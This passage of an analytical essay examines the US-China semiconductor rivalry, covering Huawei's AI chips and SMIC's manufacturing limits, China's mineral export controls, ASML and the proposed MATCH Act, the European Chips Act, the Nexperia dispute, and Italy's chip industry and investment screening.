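DeepSeek has also begun to move away from Nvidia. Startmag's *DeepSeek and Huawei challenge Nvidia*, which summarises a New York Times article, reports that DeepSeek optimised a newer model to run on Chinese-made chips. Running a finished model is easier than training one, so this doesn't yet make DeepSeek independent of Nvidia.

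### Huawei's chips and China's factories

Amighini noticed in 2019 that Huawei had stockpiled components before Washington blacklisted it, and that the ban was speeding up the company's work on its own chips. Her observation has held up. Huawei's Ascend processors now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, as reported in ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Hart (2026), in *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*, reports a projection that Huawei will have roughly 60% of the Chinese AI chip market by the end of 2026.

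Hart also reports that revenue at Biren, a smaller Chinese designer, rose by nearly 2,000% to $183.9 million in the first half of the year. The increase is so large mainly because Biren started from about $9 million. Sales in China are also a poor guide to chip quality because both governments have made Nvidia's chips hard to buy there.

Performance is a better test of whether the controls have held China back. Hart's rough estimates put Huawei's Ascend 910C at 60–70% of the speed of Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip, in running language models. The 910C performs about a seventh as many 4-bit operations as Nvidia's newer B300. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) also describes Huawei as trailing Nvidia's top chips but narrowing the gap with new chip designs, its own memory and large clusters.

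Huawei makes up for weaker chips mainly by connecting them in clusters. If one processor does a seventh of the work of a stronger one, a company can in principle connect seven of them, though this uses more electricity and more time moving data between them. It also takes many more processors, and China can't make enough. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that Huawei admits supply cannot keep up with demand. The company has brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, to early 2027, but the new design will add to supply only if a foundry can make it in volume.

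China's bottleneck is manufacturing. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, so it must use repeated exposures with older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones. In early 2025, only about 40% of Huawei's most advanced AI processors reportedly worked, up from 20% a year before. At that rate, a silicon wafer with room for 60 processors produces 24 that Huawei can sell, while a foundry with an 80% yield would get 48 from the same wafer and machine time.

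Memory is another constraint. *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that CXMT has started mass production of its fifth generation of working memory. The two products CXMT unveiled are an advance, but they are low-power chips of the kind used in phones and laptops, not the stacked HBM that AI processors need.

The American ban on finished chips gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, while the ban on chipmaking machines has limited how many of them it can serve. So far the controls have held back China's chip factories much more than its AI models. *China's technological development*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), says the controls may hinder Chinese AI in the short term but push China towards self-reliance in the long term. The long-term outcome depends largely on whether Chinese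 toolmakers can replace the foreign machines, and they have not yet produced a commercial EUV machine.

### Beijing's refusal to buy

China has also imposed its own restrictions on buying American chips. In September 2025 Beijing told its technology giants to stop buying the weaker Nvidia chips made for the Chinese market, including the H20. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *US and China seek digital sovereignty*, Beijing reasoned that buying them would mean accepting inferior technology imposed by the US and becoming more dependent on American suppliers. Officials pressed companies to justify any order for a foreign chip when a local one was available.

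The H200 was a harder decision for Beijing because it is far better than the H20, so refusing it would hurt Chinese AI companies more. When Washington opened the way for sales in January 2026, Chinese customs officers reportedly turned the chips away at first. Beijing then allowed a few large companies to order some, with conditions. It seems to be trying to give Chinese AI developers enough computing power without taking too many customers from Huawei. BISI's *Trump Reverses US AI Chip Export Policy to China* described a realistic possibility that China would use H200 purchases to learn and become self-sufficient.

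This weakens both the case for Washington to allow sales of American technology to China and the case for blocking them. Advocates of sales hoped to keep China dependent on that technology, but Beijing can limit that dependence by rationing Chinese companies' purchases.

### Minerals as a bargaining tool

China has its own chokepoint in critical minerals. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in strong magnets and electronics, and almost all the world's gallium, which is used in specialised chips. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. In December 2024, a day after the United States restricted HBM, it banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to American buyers. In April 2025, after Trump raised tariffs, it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths.

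That October Beijing went further and claimed control over some goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. The measure closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule. China suspended it for a year after Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of the month.

ISPI had recognised the strength of this position before then. *US-China Deal* (Fasulo, Morselli and colleagues, 2025), a briefing of 4 July 2025, described an agreement whose text neither side had published. China would make it easier for American companies to buy rare earths and magnets, and the United States was expected to relax some controls, particularly on chipmaking equipment and aerospace parts. ISPI judged that China had come out of the deal with a clearer understanding of its leverage through rare earths and other critical goods, and that it was an overstatement to present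 the deal as an American victory.

Later events support that judgement. Within two weeks Washington reversed its ban on the H20. China's mineral limits may not be the only cause, since Nvidia was lobbying hard for the same result. But Lutnick publicly connected the decision to the deal on magnets, after years in which Washington had defended chip controls as a matter of national security. The EU Institute for Security Studies has also argued that the mineral limits pushed Washington towards bargaining.

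China's leverage over minerals has the same weakness as the US chip controls, because each use gives the other side a reason to find new suppliers. But refineries take years to build, so Beijing can keep using this leverage for some time. In June 2026 it banned exports of dual-use materials, which have both civilian and military uses, to ten American companies (Santucci, 2026, *Colpo su colpo. La Cina mette al bando altre 10 aziende Usa*).

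China's export controls now extend to finished technology. Michelin (2026) reports in *Pechino blinda i robot* that, from 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need a licence to export certain humanoid and four-legged robots and some of their components. In ISPI's 2019 book, Lewis listed robotics as a field in which China lagged.

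## What does ISPI think the rivalry means for Europe and Italy?

ISPI's economists think the European Union needs its own strategy towards China that it can follow even without Washington's full cooperation. Zapponini (2026) quotes their July 2026 text at length in *Perché l'Europa non può più rimanere inerme con la Cina. Report Ispi*. They wrote that Brussels had started with de-risking, which means reducing dependence on China in sensitive sectors without ending trade, and had then added the wider aim of "re-balancing" a relationship it saw as increasingly lopsided. Zapponini puts the EU's trade deficit with China at close to €400 billion.

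The economists worried more about how the EU uses its tools than about how many it has. A tariff or a foreign takeover review deals with one problem, while Beijing coordinates industrial policy, national security, research and foreign policy. They feared that Brussels would lose its credibility and its ability to deter if it responded piecemeal. They also thought that confrontation without a strategy would not solve the problem.

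### ISPI's advice since 2023

Earlier ISPI texts put less distance between Europe and the United States. In the opening of a September 2023 report on industrial policy, Alessandro Gili and Davide Tentori suggested that the two could, with some oversimplification, be treated as a single Western bloc with similar values. The report was part of ISPI's *Il ritorno della geopolitica nell'industria* (2023), a project with funding from the Italian foreign ministry. Adjusting for price differences, they put the EU's share of world output at 18%, the United States' at 16% and China's at 19%. They also thought that Europe in particular had to find partners in the "Global South" because it lacks energy and raw materials.

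Filippo Fasulo presented the subject to Lombard companies in September 2024. His slides group the responses to economic insecurity into industrial policy, alliances, and sanctions and restrictions. American policy ("invest, align, compete") and European policy ("promote, partner, protect") both fit this scheme. The slides do not recommend one response over another and end with an open question about how to engage with China.

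ISPI contributors have been wary of using subsidies to build European capacity. In July 2023, Stefano Riela warned that state aid, which national governments hand out individually, could distort the single market and widen the gaps between member countries. In *The Comeback of Industrial Policy*, Gili and Tentori (2024) warned that the subsidy race could fragment world trade and even hold back technological development.

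The Istituto Affari Internazionali (IAI) in Rome has published a stronger case for working with Washington. In *Wired for Resilience*, Harithas (2025) argued that the United States and Europe should act together on chips rather than in parallel, because both can gain from coordinating to secure supply and a nationalist race would waste that opportunity. ISPI's economists agree that transatlantic coordination would make European measures more effective, but they don't want Europe to depend on it.

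Harithas has the better economic argument, since no country can make an advanced chip alone. But ISPI is more convincing on the politics, because it is hard for Europe to coordinate with a partner that changes policy as fast as the United States does. Two weeks after Harithas's paper appeared on 30 June 2025, Washington reversed its ban on Nvidia's H20 as part of its bargaining with Beijing.

### ASML and the Dutch controls

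European and American policy clash more directly over ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, than over any other company. According to IEP Bocconi's *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, American defence officials met their Dutch counterparts at the embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019. The Americans persuaded the Dutch prime minister not to renew ASML's licence to sell EUV machines to China, which was due to expire on 30 June 2019. ASML had not yet delivered any there. The Dutch government has withheld the licence ever since, according to *Tech War 2.0* (2025) from EUISS, the EU's security institute.

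The Dutch government turned to DUV machines in March 2023, when it announced that exports of the more advanced models, starting with the NXT:2000i, would need a licence. The rule took effect that September. In October the United States used its own rules to restrict exports of two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government began requiring licences for both in September 2024, so ASML then had to apply to its own government to export them.

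All these models are immersion machines, which hold a thin layer of water between the lens and the silicon. The water lets the optics use a wider cone of light, which raises the numerical aperture from about 0.93 to 1.35. With the same light and a k of 0.3, the finest line from one exposure shrinks from about 62 nanometres to 43. SMIC relies on immersion machines to make Huawei's AI processors.

China became a bigger customer for ASML after the first DUV controls:

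| Year | China's share of ASML's machine sales |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% |
| 2023 | 29% |
| 2024 | 41% |
| 2025 | 33% |

Chinese factories bought the machines they could still get, partly because they feared stricter rules, and ASML was also filling a backlog of Chinese orders. The early controls therefore limited the quality of the machines China bought much more than the quantity.

### The MATCH Act

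A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, would close this gap by banning all sales of immersion DUV machines to China. The ban would also cover support for machines ASML has already delivered, and allies would have 150 days to align their own controls, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*.

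A ban on servicing lithography machines may matter more than a ban on selling them, because the machines need spare parts, software and visits from engineers. China has been stockpiling machines for years, so a sales ban alone would mainly limit its future growth, whereas a servicing ban would gradually reduce what its existing factories can make.

According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. That is roughly a quarter of the company's 2025 revenue.

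Dutch ministers first lobbied in private. By June 2026 they were in Washington for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the foreign trade minister, left the talks mainly irritated, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*. The government's two objections are sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

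Sjoerdsma went further in parliament on 26 November, saying that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that the restrictions went "far, far too far" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He warned that ASML might be unable to do any business in China if the bill became law. Parliament rallied behind the company as a vote in Congress approached, according to *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (The Hague Insider, 2026).

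### Security or American control?

The security case for limiting exports of chipmaking machines to China is stronger than for limiting finished chips, because manufacturing is China's main constraint. A factory that buys an immersion lithography machine to make car chips can also use it to print AI processors, so a promise about its use is hard to check.

The Dutch also had their own reasons for the 2023 controls. *Reinforcing Europe's Technological Sovereignty Through Trade Measures*, a legal article in European Papers, accepts that the Dutch government acted at the US government's request, but adds that it also wanted to protect national security, avoid dependence and preserve Europe's technological lead. The article treats the controls as a successful use of European sovereignty. That is a fair reading while the Dutch government decides on each licence, but it would not hold under the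 MATCH Act, which would leave the Dutch little to decide.

The bill would also hit Chinese factories that make only mature chips, where the military argument is weaker. Dutch politicians can reasonably ask why Washington lets Nvidia sell the powerful H200 in China but would stop ASML from selling an older machine there. American supporters of the bill answer that selling chips may keep China dependent, while selling machines helps it become independent. But Washington would still decide how to divide the costs.

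Europe has some leverage. EUISS estimates that manufacturers use ASML's machines to make roughly 90% of the world's chips. IAI notes that two German companies reinforce the Dutch position: Carl Zeiss SMT makes the optics in every ASML machine, and Trumpf makes laser amplifiers for the EUV models. The Berlin institute interface argues that other countries' need for European chip technology gives Europe geopolitical leverage.

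But this leverage is hard to use. ASML depends on American technology, including EUV light sources that it builds in California, and a threat to withhold machines would hurt ASML's best customers. Export licences are also a national matter, so the Dutch government negotiates over an asset that matters to the whole EU, a good example of the fragmentation that ISPI's economists complain about.

### The November declaration on AI supply chains

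European governments were also moving closer to Washington on AI supply chain security while they argued over ASML. They did this mainly through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative that covers the supply chain from critical minerals and energy to chips. The EU signed its declaration in June 2026, as CorCom's *Pax Silica, la mossa Ue sui chip* (2026) reported. Perugini (2026), in *Pax Silica*, objected that European governments had discussed the step at length without any press coverage, so the public learned about a strategic alliance only after the fact.

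A second text, the San Francisco Declaration, followed in November. Its signatories included Japan, South Korea, India, Australia, Israel and the United Kingdom. They agreed to draw up a joint list of AI technologies and supply chains that need more protection, according to Vinciguerra (2026) in *Pax Silica. Usa e alleati firmano l'intesa per una IA protetta*.

The EU and the Netherlands were not among the first signatories. Jacob Helberg, the US under-secretary of state for economic affairs, said they would sign the following week, along with Germany and Sweden. Vinciguerra's article of 16 November describes Italy as a participant in Pax Silica but does not list it among the countries that had signed the new declaration or were about to.

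Signing the declaration would be consistent with the Dutch stand on ASML, because it describes the security of these technologies as a shared responsibility, and a joint list gives each government a say in what goes on it. The MATCH Act, by contrast, would give allies 150 days to adopt a list Congress had already written.

### The European Chips Act

The EU's main attempt to build its own capacity is the European Chips Act of 2023. *Lo European Chips Act* (Pastori, 2023) explains that the law aims to raise Europe's share of world chip production from 10% to 20% by 2030 and to mobilise €43 billion. The first of the law's three parts funds research and pilot lines, where companies can test new processes before mass production. The second lets governments subsidise factories that are the first of their kind in Europe. The third sets up a system for monitoring supply and responding to shortages.

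The 20% target is hard to reach because chip production is growing elsewhere too. If world production doubles by the end of the decade, Europe must make four times as many chips to double its share. In 2024 the Commission forecast that Europe's share would be only 11.7% in 2030. Intel had planned the largest new plant, a €30 billion project in Magdeburg, Germany, but cancelled it in July 2025.

The European Court of Auditors (2025) notes that a 2013 strategy also failed to raise the EU's share of chip production. IAI (2025) calls the present target unrealistic too. Insisa writes in *Beyond the European Chips Act* that continued dependence on China, Taiwan and the United States is holding back the EU's plans, and that the auditors' criticism has led to plans for a revised act.

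A target for overall production is also a poor measure of security. A European factory for car chips, such as TSMC's plant in Dresden, would raise Europe's share of production but would not help a data centre that needs AI processors from Taiwan.

### Nexperia and dependence on mature chips

Nexperia showed how a shortage of cheap chips can disrupt European industry. The Netherlands-based company, owned by the Chinese group Wingtech, makes simple components in huge numbers, many of them for cars. Most cost only a few cents, but a carmaker cannot finish a car without them.

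On 29 September 2025 Washington extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. Wingtech was on the list, so the rule covered its subsidiary Nexperia. The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used a Cold War-era law to take temporary control of Nexperia. Bruegel reports that he cited serious governance failings that threatened technology and production in Europe. A Dutch court then removed the Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, citing evidence that he planned to move production and intellectual property to Wingtech in China.

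Beijing stopped exports of Nexperia's chips on 4 October, and within weeks Honda had to cut car production in North America. The stoppage could do so much damage because, as Ashar (2025) pointed out in *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?*, about 80% of Nexperia's production capacity was in China. Nexperia made many of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain but sent most of them to Dongguan, China, for cutting and packaging.

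China began to allow exports for civilian use after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of October, and Karremans suspended his order in November. The dispute inside the company continued. On 11 February 2026 a Dutch court ordered an investigation of Nexperia and upheld the interim measures, according to *Europe's chip crisis* (2026) by the law firm CMS. CMS adds that carmakers had found ways round the shortage but the underlying problem remained.

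Washington's role is disputed. Court documents showed that American officials had told the Dutch in June 2025 that Nexperia would probably need a new chief executive to escape the blacklist. Karremans denied acting under American pressure. Either way, the Netherlands made a national decision about one company without a European plan for Chinese retaliation, and carmakers in several countries suffered the consequences.

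The case also shows a weakness in the Chips Act's focus on factories. Europe already made many of these wafers but lacked the cheap final stage of production. EUISS argues that Europe must reverse its industrial decline to move such bottlenecks out of China.

### Italy's chip industry

Italy is a manufacturing country that has to import most of its chips. Its carmakers, machine builders and appliance makers mainly use mature chips, so they are more exposed to a case like Nexperia than to a shortage of AI processors. In October 2026, Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni told the Senate that geopolitical tensions were affecting supply chains and industrial competitiveness, and that Europe had to respond better to outside shocks (Michelin, 2026, *Tra Washington e Pechino l'Europa cerca la sua via ai semiconduttori*).

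The Italian government has set aside almost €4 billion for chips up to 2030, according to Gambaro and Basilisco (2022) in the Italian legal site Diritto Bancario. That is a small sum for this industry. STMicroelectronics, the French-Italian company that dominates Italian chipmaking, is building a €5 billion complex in Catania, Sicily. In 2024 the European Commission approved €2 billion of Italian state aid for the complex, equal to about half of the government's original chip budget.

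The Catania complex will make chips from silicon carbide, a material that handles high voltages better than ordinary silicon and is useful in electric cars. STMicroelectronics plans to reach full capacity there in 2033. Catania also hosts one of the Chips Act's pilot lines.

STMicroelectronics makes chips for cars and industry at Agrate, near Milan, on silicon wafers 300 millimetres across. These have 2.25 times the area of the older 200-millimetre wafers, so each one yields more chips. The company plans to double output at Agrate to 4,000 wafers a week by 2027.

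Neither site makes advanced AI processors, and Italy has not tried to compete with TSMC. In *Italy's De-Risking Efforts in the Semiconductor Industry*, Insisa considers this a realistic choice for a country with limited money. He approves of Italy's investment in mature chips and advanced packaging because it limits new dependence on Chinese manufacturing. The Nexperia affair a few months later strengthened his argument about packaging.

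Italy's largest packaging project, a €3.2 billion plant in Novara announced by the Singaporean company Silicon Box, is less certain than the Catania project. The Commission approved €1.3 billion in Italian aid for the Novara plant in December 2024. STMicroelectronics' interests also do not always match Italy's. In 2023 it formed a joint venture to make silicon carbide chips in Chongqing, China, which helps it keep Chinese customers but also helps build up a rival industry.

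### Chinese investors and AI companies in Italy

Italy's main defence against unwanted takeovers is its "golden power", which lets the government block or set conditions on investments in strategic companies. The number of deals it reviews has risen significantly since the EU introduced its screening framework in 2019, according to Decode39's *China’s investment in Italy enters a more selective phase*, which summarises ISPI's 2026 report on the subject. The government has often imposed strict conditions on ownership, management and strategic technology instead of blocking deals.

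The Italian government has also used this power to protect chip technology. In 2021 it stopped a Chinese buyer from taking control of LPE, a company near Milan that makes equipment for producing silicon carbide chips. Two years later it limited the influence of Pirelli's Chinese shareholder, partly to protect a sensor that Pirelli puts in its tyres.

ISPI presents Italy's golden power as a way to balance openness with economic security. This balance is difficult because Italy now attracts so little Chinese money. Chinese direct investment was about €163 million in 2025, according to Rossi, or roughly 2% of the value of the Pirelli takeover ten years earlier. Machinery received the largest share, which ISPI attributes to continued Chinese interest in Italian manufacturing know-how. Rome may therefore have the most reason to check the investments that are most useful to Chinese companies.

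Screening takeovers does little to stop a company from using Chinese AI. In July 2026, US State Department officials were increasingly worried about partnerships between European and Chinese companies around the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, according to Decode39's *Washington's warning to Rome*. They feared that businesses would choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, and that Europe would come to depend on them before any government had made a decision.

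The article's main Italian example is a technology centre in Turin that receives EU funding. Its programme manager, Paolo Brizzi, met a Chinese company at the conference and told Chinese state television that he wanted to develop solutions together and apply Chinese innovations in Italy. The meeting and his remarks show interest in cooperation, but they are not evidence of a contract or a transfer of sensitive technology.

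Decode39 compares the situation with the earlier dispute over Chinese 5G equipment. Huawei also won customers by being cheaper, but an open Chinese AI model gives its supplier less control over the customer. An Italian company can download the model and run it on its own servers, so its data need not go to China, and it can switch to another model far more easily than a telecoms company can replace its masts. The risk is greater when the company uses a service that runs in China or builds its products around one Chinese supplier.
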